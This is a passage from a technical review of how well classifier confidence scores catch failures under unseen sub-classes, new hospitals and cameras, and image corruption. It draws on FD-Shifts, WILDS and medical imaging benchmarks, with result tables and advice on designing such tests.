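Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, found much the same with other networks and more collections. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are two of the BREEDS tasks. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad classes with 383 familiar and 3,872 unseen sub-classes. The iNaturalist test asks for the biological order of a plant, animal or fungus and holds out half of the species. The network is a ResNet-50, except on CIFAR-100, where it is the smaller ResNet-18:

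| Collection | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Failure AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 93.1 → 78.3 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 92.8 → 74.8 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 91.7 → 75.7 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 89.5 → 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 89.4 → 73.3 |

The CIFAR-100 row gives the comparison missing from FD-Shifts, although Su and colleagues hold out two of the five sub-classes in each group instead of one. Each figure comes from a single training run. The researchers report that a second run gave similar calibration gaps, but both runs held out the same sub-classes, so the effect of choosing different ones is unknown.

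### Why these failures may be hard to catch

Corruption can weaken an image's features and so lower the confidence score, but this does not happen with a sharp photograph of an unseen breed. If the unseen variant also looks like a typical member of the wrong class, the network's features may place it well inside that class's region, and the softmax baseline will then be high. The unseen benign lesions with rough skin that Bungert and colleagues describe seem to be an example.

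Su and colleagues tested the first half of the argument by comparing unseen sub-classes with corruption that lowered accuracy by the same amount. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs of familiar sub-classes and estimated the severity at which each one reduced accuracy as much as the unseen sub-classes did. At that severity, mean confidence fell by 17.3 points on average over four collections, compared with only 9.9 points on the unseen sub-classes.

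That contrast may not hold for the classifiers most people use. The networks in the main experiment started from random weights, whereas many developers start from a pretrained network. With a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, confidence fell by almost the same amount for each point of accuracy lost, 0.52 points on unseen sub-classes and 0.56 under corruption. The experiment also compared average confidence, not how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether failure AUROC falls further on unseen variants than under equally harmful corruption.

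Averages also understate how responsive the score is. On ImageNet-25, 80 per cent of predictions for familiar sub-classes and 50 per cent of those for unseen ones had a confidence above about 0.93. With a threshold at that level, coverage would therefore be 30 points lower on unseen sub-classes than on familiar ones, a difference about as large as the fall in accuracy. The system would reject half of the images from unseen sub-classes, although it would still accept many wrong predictions.

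Results with the Mahalanobis distance give some support to the idea that unseen variants lie inside the region of a known class. In the networks that Su and colleagues trained from scratch, this distance had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.47 for distinguishing unseen sub-classes from familiar ones, slightly worse than chance. The unseen images were no farther from the training classes than the familiar images. The researchers' explanation is that training on the label "dog" alone draws all breeds together in feature space, so a new breed lands among them.

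This result covers all unseen images, including those that the classifier labels correctly. The FD-Shifts figure of 63.4 per cent concerns failures, and means that misclassified images lay only a little farther from the nearest class than correctly classified ones. That could also happen if all the unseen images were far from the nearest class. Su and colleagues found that, with the pretrained network, the Mahalanobis distance did detect unseen sub-classes, with an AUROC of 0.75.

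Santurkar and colleagues retrained only the last layer of trained networks, using images of the held-out sub-classes, and accuracy on those sub-classes rose considerably. This is evidence that the features had kept much of the information that separates the right class from the wrong ones.

The argument is therefore plausible for networks trained from scratch and unsettled for pretrained ones. A builder can test it by comparing each failure's distance from the predicted class with the distances of correctly labelled, familiar images of that class. If the two ranges overlap heavily, a distance score is unlikely to catch the failures.

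Recalibration does not solve the problem. Su and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on familiar sub-classes, which lowered the calibration error on unseen ones by 18 to 57 per cent but never to the level for familiar ones. A much higher temperature, fitted on the unseen images, nearly removed the error but made confidence too low on familiar images. Applying it only to unseen sub-classes would require a reliable way to detect them, which the softmax baseline does not provide. At a threshold that flags 5 per cent of familiar images, the baseline flagged only 12 to 16 per cent of unseen ones on the three ImageNet-based collections.

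### When pretraining includes the "unseen" variants

A held-out sub-class is unseen only if the network was never trained on it at any stage, including pretraining. The ViT in FD-Shifts was pretrained on ImageNet, so it had probably already trained on most of the test images in the BREEDS benchmark Entity-13, with the breed or type as the label. Entity-13 has 167,592 test images from 130 held-out sub-classes. ImageNet's official validation set has 50 images per class, or 6,500 for those sub-classes, so at least 161,000 of the test images must come from ImageNet's training set.

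Because of this leakage, the table probably overstates how well a ViT would do on sub-classes it had never seen. The leakage may also explain part of the ViT's accuracy advantage over the CNN. Even with the leakage, the ViT's confidence score ranked failures no better than the CNN's.

Training from random weights avoids the problem, and Su and colleagues do this in all their main experiments. However, a ViT learns poorly from so few images. Theirs reached only 63.2 per cent on the familiar sub-classes of Nonliving-26, against 84.0 for the ResNet-50. The other solution is to choose held-out sub-classes that the pretraining set lacks. ImageNet-25 makes this possible because its unseen sub-classes appear only in the larger version of ImageNet, which has about 22,000 classes. The pretrained network in their experiment was trained on the usual 1,000-class version.

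Even without leakage, that network had an advantage because it had learned to tell the familiar sub-classes apart before it was trained on the broad labels. This may be why the unseen sub-classes stood out in its feature space. A clinic can make the same check by finding out which images its network was pretrained on. Everyday photographs are unlikely to include many examples of a rare skin lesion, but a large medical collection might.

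### Odd groupings and distant variants

Some super-classes group objects that have little in common beyond a label. In Entity-13, the "instrument" class has padlocks, syringes and steel drums in its training images, and salt shakers, accordions and screwdrivers in its test images. In Entity-30, another of the BREEDS tasks, knee pads count as footwear. Errors on these classes don't necessarily mean the classifier misread the image, because nothing in the training images shows how broad the label is. Santurkar and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy varied widely between super-classes, but could not tell whether the cause was the breadth of the super-classes or a weakness in the classifier.

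Held-out variants can also be very different from everything in training. The Entity-13 classifier has seen three breeds of dog, so a pug differs only modestly from its training images, but it has seen nothing like an armadillo. Both count as sub-class shift under the label list, but to the classifier an armadillo is much like a new class, and any correct answer may be luck.

In ImageNet-25, the drop in accuracy varied widely between classes. Accuracy on dogs, with 117 breeds in training, fell from 98.7 to 96.0 per cent. Accuracy on big cats, with three sub-classes in training, fell from 96.0 to 5.3 per cent, about the same as guessing among 25 classes. Mean confidence on big cats was still around 86 per cent. ImageNet-25 also has a separate "cat" class, so some of these errors may be due to an unclear boundary between the two classes. Checking which classes the classifier predicted instead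 would show whether they are.

Across the 25 classes, overconfidence on unseen sub-classes was lower for classes with more sub-classes in training (rank correlation −0.82). Su and colleagues then increased the number of training sub-classes from one to four while keeping the number of images fixed, and accuracy on unseen sub-classes rose from 26.1 to 45.8 per cent. The choice of training variants can therefore make the same held-out variants look easy or hard, so benchmark builders should list both the training and held-out variants.

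A test can vary the distance between familiar and unseen sub-classes. Santurkar and colleagues describe easier splits, where the two share a close parent in the hierarchy, and harder splits, where they are far apart. In iNaturalist, a new species may belong to a familiar genus, a new genus in a familiar family, or a new family in a familiar order. Reporting results separately for each level is more useful than reporting one average. The sorting task for people can set the maximum distance. If people who have seen the training images cannot place a variant, its results belong in a separate row, next to those for new classes.

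### Recent work and vision-language models

There is still little evidence on confidence scores under sub-class shift. Jaeger and colleagues knew of no earlier study when they built FD-Shifts, and as of August 2026, Su and colleagues knew of none on calibration under this shift. Su and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and they list vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, as untested.

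*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes close to testing confidence scores on unseen variants of known classes. It tests a new score for detecting errors when the labels are super-classes at two levels of a hierarchy, and reports that the score beats all its competitors. On ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, the softmax baseline did best. The super-class result is evidence about unseen variants only if those variants were absent from the model's training data, which is very hard to establish for a model trained on images from the web.

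Another approach, conformal prediction, gives each image a set of labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) extends it to changes in subpopulations. Su and colleagues group this extension with methods that give more weight to calibration images resembling the new ones. They doubt that such methods can help with a variant that is missing altogether, because the calibration set has almost no images like it.

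## Building a test for new sites, cameras and scanners

A new hospital or camera can change every image a classifier receives, even if all the classes and variants are familiar. To test this, the builder needs a collection that records where each image came from, so that some sources can supply the training images and others only test images. Splitting the images at random won't work, because every hospital would then appear in both the training and test sets. CAMELYON17, a competition on breast cancer slides, had this problem, with slides from all five hospitals in both sets.

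Koh and colleagues rearranged that collection for WILDS so that the test hospital supplies no training images. They did the same with the cameras in iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. FD-Shifts uses both collections:

| | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 455,954 small patches cut from slides of lymph-node tissue | 203,029 photographs from fixed cameras that heat or movement triggers |
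| Task | Tumour or no tumour | 182 animal species |
| Sources | 5 hospitals | 323 cameras |
| Split | 3 hospitals for training, 1 for tuning, 1 for testing | Over 200 cameras for training, the rest for tuning and testing |

These are the FD-Shifts results for the CNN with the softmax baseline, with familiar sources first and new ones second:

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
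| Camelyon17, new hospital | 94.0 → 73.9 | 89.2 → 71.2 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 76.2 → 73.2 | 89.1 → 90.3 |

At the new hospital, the classifier makes more than four times as many errors, and the confidence score becomes much worse at ranking them. On the new cameras, accuracy falls by only three points and the ranking improves slightly. The ViT's failure AUROC also falls at the new hospital, from 98.1 to 78.6 per cent, and rises on the new cameras, from 86.5 to 89.0 per cent. One plausible reason is that a network trained on images from more than 200 cameras has learned to ignore many differences between cameras, while one trained on images from three hospitals has seen much less variety.

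Neither result is a fair estimate of the effect of a typical new site, because Koh and colleagues included a collection in WILDS only if its shift caused a large drop in performance. They left out several real shifts that did little harm.

### How many sites to hold out

With only five hospitals, the results depend heavily on which one is used for testing. Koh and colleagues picked the one whose patches looked most different from the others. They tried three training methods designed for shifts, and accuracy was about 86 per cent at the tuning hospital but 60 to 68 per cent at the test hospital. Part of that gap arises because they stopped training when accuracy at the tuning hospital was highest. Even so, they conclude that testing at a single new hospital may not be enough.

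The test set has 85,054 patches, but they come from ten slides at one hospital, and neighbouring patches overlap by two thirds of their width. If the builder treats the patches as independent, the calculated margin of error will be too small, and it won't account for differences between hospitals.

A better design holds out each hospital in turn and trains a new classifier each time. This gives five results without permanently removing any hospital from training, but with ten training runs per held-out hospital, it takes 50 runs. The builder should report all five results, because an average could hide one hospital where the confidence score fails.

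A collection with hundreds of cameras doesn't need rotation, because a random split puts many cameras on each side. The builder can estimate the margin of error by resampling whole cameras instead of single photographs.

A single collection also can't represent all domain shifts, because the same confidence score can rank best on one and worst on another. By AURC, ConfidNet was the best of the twelve CNN scores at the new Camelyon17 hospital, with 0.132 against 0.143 for the softmax baseline. On the new iWildCam cameras it was the worst, with 0.144 against 0.070.

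### Which site to tune on

If researchers use the test hospital to choose the learning rate, when to stop training or any settings of the confidence score, that hospital is no longer new. Koh and colleagues therefore set aside another unseen hospital for tuning, and a separate group of cameras for iWildCam. In their experiments, this gave accuracy on new sources at least as good as tuning on familiar ones.

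Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite on DomainBed, another set of domain tests. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement, since DomainBed has few domains and some differ greatly, such as cartoons and photographs. Results on a single unusual domain may not predict results on the next one. The same risk exists with five hospitals, so it is worth checking whether tuning on a different hospital would have led to different settings.

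Choosing a confidence score using only images from familiar sites can mean picking one of the worst for a new site. FD-Shifts tuned on 1,000 images from familiar sources. In its Camelyon17 results, two DeepGamblers scores had the best AURC of the twelve CNN scores at the familiar hospitals, 0.0041 and 0.0043, against 0.0101 for the softmax baseline. At the new hospital, the same two scores ranked tenth and eleventh.

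The ViT is a more extreme example. Its accuracy at the familiar hospitals was 99.6 per cent both with and without Monte Carlo dropout. At the new hospital it was 60.5 per cent with dropout and 83.4 per cent without. The learning rates again differed, by a factor of three, so dropout may not be the cause. Jaeger and colleagues chose each learning rate from a single training run, using validation images on which the classifier made almost no errors. Tiny differences in AURC on those images may have determined the choice of learning rate, which may in turn have greatly affected accuracy at the new hospital.

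The FD-Shifts splits leave out only the 34,904 Camelyon17 patches that WILDS reserves for tuning, which come from another hospital. A builder could use these patches to choose settings or to test on a second new hospital, but not both.

### New conditions, new class frequencies or harder images

Accuracy can fall at a new site for reasons other than unfamiliar conditions. The site may have more images of classes on which the classifier was already less accurate. Its images may also be harder for any classifier, including one trained there.

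Camelyon17 includes equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital, so a change in the proportion of tumours can't explain the drop. This balancing makes the test less realistic, because normal patches originally outnumbered tumour patches in all but one slide. Suppose a classifier gets 60 per cent of tumour patches and 88 per cent of normal patches right. Its accuracy is 74 per cent on the balanced test but 86.6 per cent on slides where one patch in twenty shows a tumour. Publishing results for each class separately lets readers calculate the accuracy for their own proportions.

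In iWildCam, each camera has its own mix of animals as well as its own lighting, angle and background. The builder can separate the two effects by giving each photograph from a new camera the weight

w(y) = share of species y on familiar cameras / share of species y on new cameras

Suppose that deer make up 80 per cent of the photographs on familiar cameras and foxes 20 per cent, while the new cameras have equal numbers of each. The classifier labels 90 per cent of deer and 50 per cent of foxes correctly on all cameras. Accuracy then falls from 82 per cent on the familiar cameras to 70 per cent on the new ones, only because the mix of species has changed. Weighting the new photographs to match the familiar mix brings accuracy back to 82 per cent. If it rose only to 76 per cent, something other than the species mix would account for half of the drop. The method fails for species that never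 appear on the new cameras, and it is unreliable for those with only a few photographs.

To find out whether a new site's images are simply harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0 to 82.9 per cent, so unfamiliarity explains a good part of the drop from the 93.2 per cent at familiar hospitals. The rest could be because the images are harder, but also because one slide is very little to learn from.

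Records of police stops in New York showed a different pattern. The task was to predict whether a person had a weapon, and training on the locations with the worst results did not improve results there. This suggested that the cause was noisy data rather than a shift, so the benchmark leaves the records out.

FD-Shifts doesn't compare confidence scores from classifiers trained with and without slides from the new hospital. Failure AUROC may fall there partly because errors on that hospital's slides are harder to detect, even with a classifier trained on them. A test builder could check this by training one network with a few of the new hospital's slides and another without them, then calculating failure AUROC for both on the remaining slides.

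### How many training runs

Koh and colleagues trained the same network on Camelyon17 ten times, changing only the random seed. Mean accuracy at the new hospital was 70.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. The standard error of a mean over n runs is the standard deviation divided by √n, so it is 3.7 points for three runs and 2.0 for ten. If two training methods both vary this much and have ten runs each, the difference between their means has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so a gap of five points could be due to chance.

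For this reason, Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on Camelyon17 and three on the other WILDS collections. Jaeger and colleagues used ten runs for the CNN, as advised, but five for the ViT. Some networks do well at both familiar and new hospitals, but training and tuning results do not reliably identify them in advance. Reporting only the best run would therefore describe a classifier that nobody could have reliably chosen beforehand.

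Comparing confidence scores takes fewer runs than this suggests if they use the same trained classifier. ConfidNet is added to a finished classifier, so the builder can compare it with the softmax baseline in each run, and much of the variation between runs cancels out. The FD-Shifts tables give only averages, so it is unclear whether ConfidNet's small lead at the new hospital appeared in most runs or only a few. Publishing the difference for each run would settle this, but even many runs would not show how the scores perform at another hospital.

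### Three tests with almost the same accuracy

Three of the FD-Shifts tests leave the CNN with an accuracy of about 73 per cent, which makes it possible to see how much the confidence score adds. All the figures below are for the softmax baseline. The AUGRC values come from applying its formula to the average accuracy and failure AUROC:

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Failure AUROC (%) | AUGRC | AURC | Calibration error |
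|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 72.8 | 86.5 | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.16 |
| New Camelyon17 hospital | 73.9 | 71.2 | 0.090 | 0.143 | 0.14 |
| New iWildCam cameras | 73.2 | 90.3 | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.11 |

Averaged over all coverages, there are about 640 silent failures per 10,000 images on corrupted CIFAR-10 and about 900 at the new hospital. The new hospital has 40 per cent more even though the classifier makes slightly fewer errors there. A robustness benchmark that measures only accuracy would rate the two tests as about equally hard.

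The whole difference in AUGRC comes from the ranking. With a perfect confidence score, AUGRC would be 0.037 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.034 at the new hospital. Imperfect ranking adds 0.027 on CIFAR-10 and 0.056 at the hospital. The softmax baseline achieves 73 per cent of the possible improvement over random scores on the corrupted images, but only 42 per cent at the new hospital.

This is not a direct comparison between corruption and domain shift, because the datasets and networks also differ. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of everyday objects, while Camelyon17 has two classes of tissue. The score also ranked failures less well on Camelyon17 before any shift, with a failure AUROC of 89.2 per cent against 93.7 per cent on CIFAR-10. That difference accounts for 4.5 of the 15.3 points between the two datasets under shift.

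The AUGRC values are approximate, as they were for corruption. The AURC values do not have this problem, since Jaeger and colleagues calculated them from the predictions and then averaged. They too are much worse for the new hospital than for the corrupted images.

The ViT results make it less likely that the network explains everything, because the ViT has the same architecture and pretraining for every collection. It is less accurate on corrupted CIFAR-100 images than on images from the new hospital (77.0 against 83.4 per cent), but its failure AUROC is higher on the corrupted images (87.3 against 78.6 per cent).

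The comparison supports measuring the confidence score separately in every domain test, because a builder cannot predict the number of silent failures from accuracy under a shift. It does not support the broader conclusion that domain shift is worse for confidence scores than corruption, since iWildCam is also a domain test and has the best ranking of the three.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested selective classification on Camelyon17 and found that the shortfall from a perfect score grew at the new hospital. Excess AURC for the softmax baseline, calculated from the FD-Shifts averages, rises from about 0.008 at the familiar hospitals to 0.106 at the new one, but stays at about 0.03 on iWildCam. Rabanser and Papernot describe classifiers under shift as confidently wrong, which fits the hospital result much better than the camera result.

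### Why good calibration does not ensure good ranking

Some of the broadest recent work on natural shifts measures calibration rather than ranking. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with between 2 and 345 classes. The tasks include Camelyon17, iWildCam, two BREEDS tasks, mammograms from new scanners, and chest X-rays and retinal images from new sources. The researchers combined five ways of training a classifier with ten ways of adjusting its probabilities afterwards.

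Classifiers that started from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, with or without a shift. Averaging several networks also improved calibration. For a single network, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated images, here photographs of textures, to the set used to adjust the probabilities. But methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on unshifted images.

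These findings are useful to a clinic that shows probabilities to its doctors, but they don't show which score will separate correct predictions from failures. Suppose a classifier gives every patch at the new Camelyon17 hospital a confidence of 0.739. Since 73.9 per cent of its predictions are correct, its calibration is perfect, but its failure AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate the correct predictions from the failures. If it instead gave every correct prediction 0.99 and every failure 0.98, a threshold between the two would separate them perfectly, but its calibration would be very poor.

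Temperature scaling shows why the usual repair has so little effect on ranking. With two classes and a temperature of T, the higher probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ/T))

where γ is the gap between the two logits. A larger gap gives a higher probability whatever the value of T, so the order of the images never changes. On Camelyon17, temperature scaling therefore can't improve the failure AUROC of the softmax baseline, no matter how well someone chooses T.

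With more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of the images. Take two images in a ten-class task. In the first, one class has a logit 2 below the highest, and the other eight are far lower. In the second, all nine other classes have logits 5 below the highest. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.94, so the second image ranks higher. At T = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.58, so the first ranks higher. Such changes can help a little, but Rabanser and Papernot found on CIFAR-100 that temperature scaling improved calibration and left the shortfall in selective accuracy largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which can reorder the images much more, reduced the shortfall most.

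Two of the methods in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues choose a separate temperature for each image, so they can change how images rank by confidence even with two classes. A benchmark should therefore report failure AUROC, which measures how well the ranking separates correct predictions from wrong ones, as calibration error does not. It can be calculated from the same outputs with almost no extra computation.

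FD-Shifts includes a case where the confidence score with worse calibration was much better at ranking failures. At the familiar Camelyon17 hospitals, ConfidNet had a calibration error of 0.05, against 0.01 for the softmax baseline, but a failure AUROC of 95.6 per cent, against 89.2. Calibration and failure ranking also differ in the table of three tests, where calibration error is slightly better at the new hospital than on corrupted CIFAR-10, but failure AUROC is much worse.

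### Shared patients and locations

A patient may have slides at both a held-out hospital and a training hospital, and a held-out wildlife camera may cover the same waterhole as a training camera. The builder should therefore check patient IDs and camera locations as well as source names. If the same patient or place appears in both the training and test images, the shift will look less harmful than it is.

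Sharing can distort the unshifted test in the opposite direction. If a builder splits Camelyon17 patches at random within the familiar hospitals, some test patches will share two thirds of their pixels with a training patch. This overlap will make the classifier look better at the familiar hospitals than it would on new patients there, and will account for part of the apparent drop at the new hospital. Both test sets should contain only patients who are not in the training data, so that the hospital is the only planned difference between them.

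### Rare classes behind a good average

On iWildCam, the classifier loses little accuracy on new cameras but does much worse on rare species. Koh and colleagues use macro F1 because rare and endangered animals are the most important to monitor. For each species, the F1 score combines the share of its photographs that the classifier identifies correctly with the share of predictions for that species that are correct. Macro F1 is the average over species, so a species with ten photographs counts as much as one with ten thousand. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on new cameras, a loss of about a third, whereas accuracy in FD-Shifts fell by only three points. The two drops were measured on separately trained networks, so the comparison is rough.

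Like accuracy, failure AUROC is hardly affected by a rare species, because it is calculated over all 42,791 photographs from new cameras in the FD-Shifts test. A confidence score could therefore reach 90.3 per cent and still give high confidence to most errors on endangered animals. No published FD-Shifts result shows whether this happens.

To test a classifier on new cameras, a builder can set a confidence threshold using photographs from familiar cameras, then measure the share of each species' photographs from the new cameras that become silent failures, meaning wrong predictions with confidence above the threshold. Averaging these shares with equal weight for each species keeps common animals from dominating the result. Species with very few photographs need to be grouped, because otherwise a single image could strongly affect the average.

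### What a site label contains

Moving to a new hospital changes several things at once. Koh and colleagues report that differences in staining, which dyes tissue to make it visible under a microscope, are the main source of variation between the Camelyon17 hospitals. Hospitals also differ in their scanners, their patients' age and health, and how often they see each type of cancer. Even within one hospital, the scanner or the technician can affect a model's results.

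The builder can change some of these separately. Software can adjust the colours of the new hospital's slides to match those of the training slides. If this brings the failure AUROC back towards 89.2 per cent, staining caused much of the loss. Scanning the same glass slides on a second machine isolates the scanner's effect.

When rescanning is impossible, a collection in which several hospitals share the same types of scanner allows four tests:

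| | Familiar scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar hospital | Unshifted test | Mostly the effect of the scanner |
| New hospital | Staining and patients | The full change of site |

The top right test often takes the least work, since a hospital that buys a new scanner only has to keep the slides from that scanner. The test is informative only if the hospital does not reserve the new scanner for particular patients or types of tissue.

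Separate tests can still miss failures that appear only when several things change together. In a WILDS dataset of satellite images, accuracy differed between world regions only when the images also came from later years than the training images. Testing regions and years one at a time would have missed the weak regions. The benchmark should therefore include the full change of site, even if it also tests staining, scanners and patients separately.

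## What a benchmark hides when it leaves shifts out

The shifts included in a benchmark can affect which confidence score ranks first. FD-Shifts covers enough kinds of shift to show this, since a different score comes first when the ranking is recomputed without some of its tests.

### One set of results, two rankings

For the ViT, Jaeger and colleagues rank nine scores by AURC on each test, with 1 as the best. Eleven of the tests use images from new classes. In six others the correct answer is still on the classifier's list, with two tests each for corruption, sub-class shift and domain shift. Averaging the published ranks within each group gives:

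| Confidence score (ViT) | Mean rank, 11 new-class tests | Mean rank, 6 other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit with dropout | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Expected entropy with dropout | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Maximum logit | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Predictive entropy with dropout | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Predictive entropy | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Softmax with dropout | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Mutual information with dropout | 6.6 | 6.2 |
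| Softmax baseline | 6.7 | 1.7 |

The softmax baseline ranks last if the benchmark tests only on new classes. On the six other shifts it ranks second, just behind predictive entropy, and the two methods that score best on new classes rank lowest.

The overall ranking depends on how the 17 tests are weighted. If every test counts equally, Mahalanobis distance is first with a mean rank of 4.1 and the softmax baseline is seventh with 4.9, but only because eleven of the tests involve new classes. If those eleven tests as a group count as much as the other six, predictive entropy is first with a mean rank of 3.5, the softmax baseline is third and Mahalanobis distance is fifth.

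Differences in accuracy explain almost none of the reversal between Mahalanobis distance and the softmax baseline. Their classifiers have the same accuracy, to one decimal place, on 16 of the 17 tests. On the other test, new iWildCam cameras, accuracy is 72.0 against 74.0 per cent, but by the AUGRC formula about four fifths of the AUGRC gap comes from ranking. A likely reason for the reversal is that Mahalanobis distance measures how unfamiliar an image is, which helps when every unfamiliar image is a failure but hurts when the classifier labels many of them correctly.

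The distance doesn't do well on every new-class test either. On unseen animals in iWildCam it ranks last, with a failure AUROC of 71.3 per cent against 86.1 for the softmax baseline. Mutual information ranks eighth of nine there, although in theory it isolates the model's own uncertainty, which should be high on new classes.

Ranks also don't show how large a difference is, as Jaeger and colleagues warn. When the ViT trained on house numbers is tested on CIFAR-10 images, Mahalanobis distance ranks first with an AURC of 0.049 and the softmax baseline ranks ninth with 0.053. On the unseen sub-classes of BREEDS, the softmax baseline ties for first with 0.105 and Mahalanobis distance is last with 0.159. Both tests count as a gap of eight places when ranks are averaged, although the gap in AURC is more than ten times as large on BREEDS.

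Sub-class shift and domain shift can disagree as well. On the CNN, the softmax score that combines DeepGamblers training with dropout ranks first of twelve on BREEDS and eleventh at the new Camelyon17 hospital. This time most of the effect comes from accuracy:

| Test | AUGRC, softmax baseline | AUGRC, DeepGamblers softmax | Share of the gap due to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS, unseen sub-classes | 0.117 | 0.112 | About 70% |
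| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.090 | 0.145 | About two thirds |

These values come from the AUGRC formula and the published averages. The shares depend slightly on whether one changes accuracy or failure AUROC first. First place on BREEDS is weak evidence because eight of the twelve scores have an AURC between 0.167 and 0.176. The loss at the hospital is much larger, and a benchmark with only sub-class tests would not show it.

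### Four medical tasks

Bungert and colleagues extended the FD-Shifts approach to medicine, with four tasks and three training runs per result. They used the type of classifier behind the leading published results on each dataset. Besides the skin lesions, the tasks are:

- Chest X-rays: the researchers pooled three public collections (CheXpert, NIH and MIMIC) and kept only the classes common to all three. For domain shift, they held out either CheXpert or the NIH images.
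- Cell microscopy: the fluorescence images of the RxRx1 collection come from 51 recording batches, and ten of these batches form the domain test.
- Lung nodules: each nodule supplies five neighbouring slices from a CT scan. Four raters had scored its malignancy from 1 to 5, and an average above 2 counts as malignant. For sub-class shift, the researchers held out nodules with spiky surfaces or with low texture ratings.

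The table gives AURC in per cent, with the lowest value in each row in bold. "DeepGamblers softmax" again includes dropout, and "DeepGamblers abstention" uses the extra output that the method adds to the classifier.

| Test | Softmax baseline | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet | DeepGamblers softmax | DeepGamblers abstention | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, unshifted | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | **14.4** | 19.4 | 14.7 |
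| X-ray, corruption | 18.6 | **17.9** | 18.5 | 19.0 | 26.5 | 18.4 |
| X-ray, domain | 23.1 | **22.1** | 22.8 | 24.4 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| Skin, unshifted | **0.544** | **0.544** | 0.581 | 0.611 | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| Skin, corruption | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.979 | **0.893** | 1.46 | 1.08 |
| Skin, domain | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.806 | **0.787** | 1.32 | 0.882 |
| Skin, sub-class | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 46.8 | **45.5** |
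| Cells, unshifted | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | **7.46** | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| Cells, corruption | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 | **54.3** | 55.0 | 62.3 |
| Cells, domain | 32.4 | **31.8** | 61.9 | 33.2 | 38.1 | 51.4 |
| Nodules, unshifted | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.77 | **3.97** | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| Nodules, corruption | 8.18 | **7.13** | 7.50 | 9.04 | 8.95 | 9.41 |
| Nodules, sub-class | 12.1 | **11.5** | 15.7 | 12.9 | 15.0 | 20.2 |

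The study also tests three entropy scores, which stay within 0.8 points of the matching softmax score in every row.

The lung nodule results show most clearly what an unshifted test can hide. The two DeepGamblers scores and the DeVries and Taylor score have the three lowest AURCs of the nine scores on unshifted nodules, and the three highest under corruption. A developer who tested only on unshifted images would expect DeepGamblers softmax to have an AURC two fifths lower than the baseline's, but on noisy or blurred scans its AURC would be higher than the baseline's.

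Bungert and colleagues judge softmax with dropout the best score overall and find that no specialised method beats the softmax baselines across the whole range. They also conclude that the systems aren't reliable enough for high-stakes clinical use, and report substantial rates of silent failure in three of the four tasks.

The skin lesion values are identical with and without dropout in all four rows. Averaging over dropout passes would normally change at least the last digit, so dropout may not have been active in that network. If so, the skin results can't be used to judge dropout.

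### Opposite results within one kind of shift

Each corruption figure in the table averages over types and intensities, and the domain figures for skin and X-rays average over two sources. Behind these averages, Bungert and colleagues found several cases in which the same score did well on one variant of a shift and badly on another:

| Task | Better on | Worse on |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, score of DeVries and Taylor | Images from Memorial Sloan Kettering, where it beat every other score | Images from Hospital Clínic Barcelona |
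| Chest X-rays, adding dropout | Brightened images | Darkened images |
| Lung nodules, DeepGamblers abstention with dropout | Brightened or darkened images; spiky nodules | Noisy images; nodules with low texture ratings |

A developer would recommend dropout after testing only on brightened X-rays but advise against it after testing only on darkened ones, and could accurately report either test as a test of "corruption".

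The researchers suggest that gaining reliability on one variant means losing it on another. Chance could also explain the reversals, since testing nine scores on many variants with three runs each will produce some by luck. Chance is least convincing as an explanation for the X-rays, where darkening made dropout worse for every score and at every intensity, although those results come from the same few trained networks and so aren't independent. More training runs would help separate the two explanations.

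Two scores can also conflict on a single image. In one case from an unfamiliar clinic, the softmax baseline gave a wrong prediction a low score, so a doctor would have seen it, while DeepGamblers gave the same prediction a high score. Bungert and colleagues found such cases with a tool that plots the network's features in three dimensions and shows the image behind each point. A simpler way to compare two scores is to list the failures that only one of them catches.

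### Who tests on what

Few benchmarks include as many kinds of shift as these two. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) compared nine scores on six medical datasets and found that no advanced score consistently beat the softmax baseline. They set out to test only on images from the training distribution. However, the training and test images in one dataset, a set of colon tissue images called PathMNIST, come from different clinical centres, so the study also includes a domain shift that isn't labelled as one.

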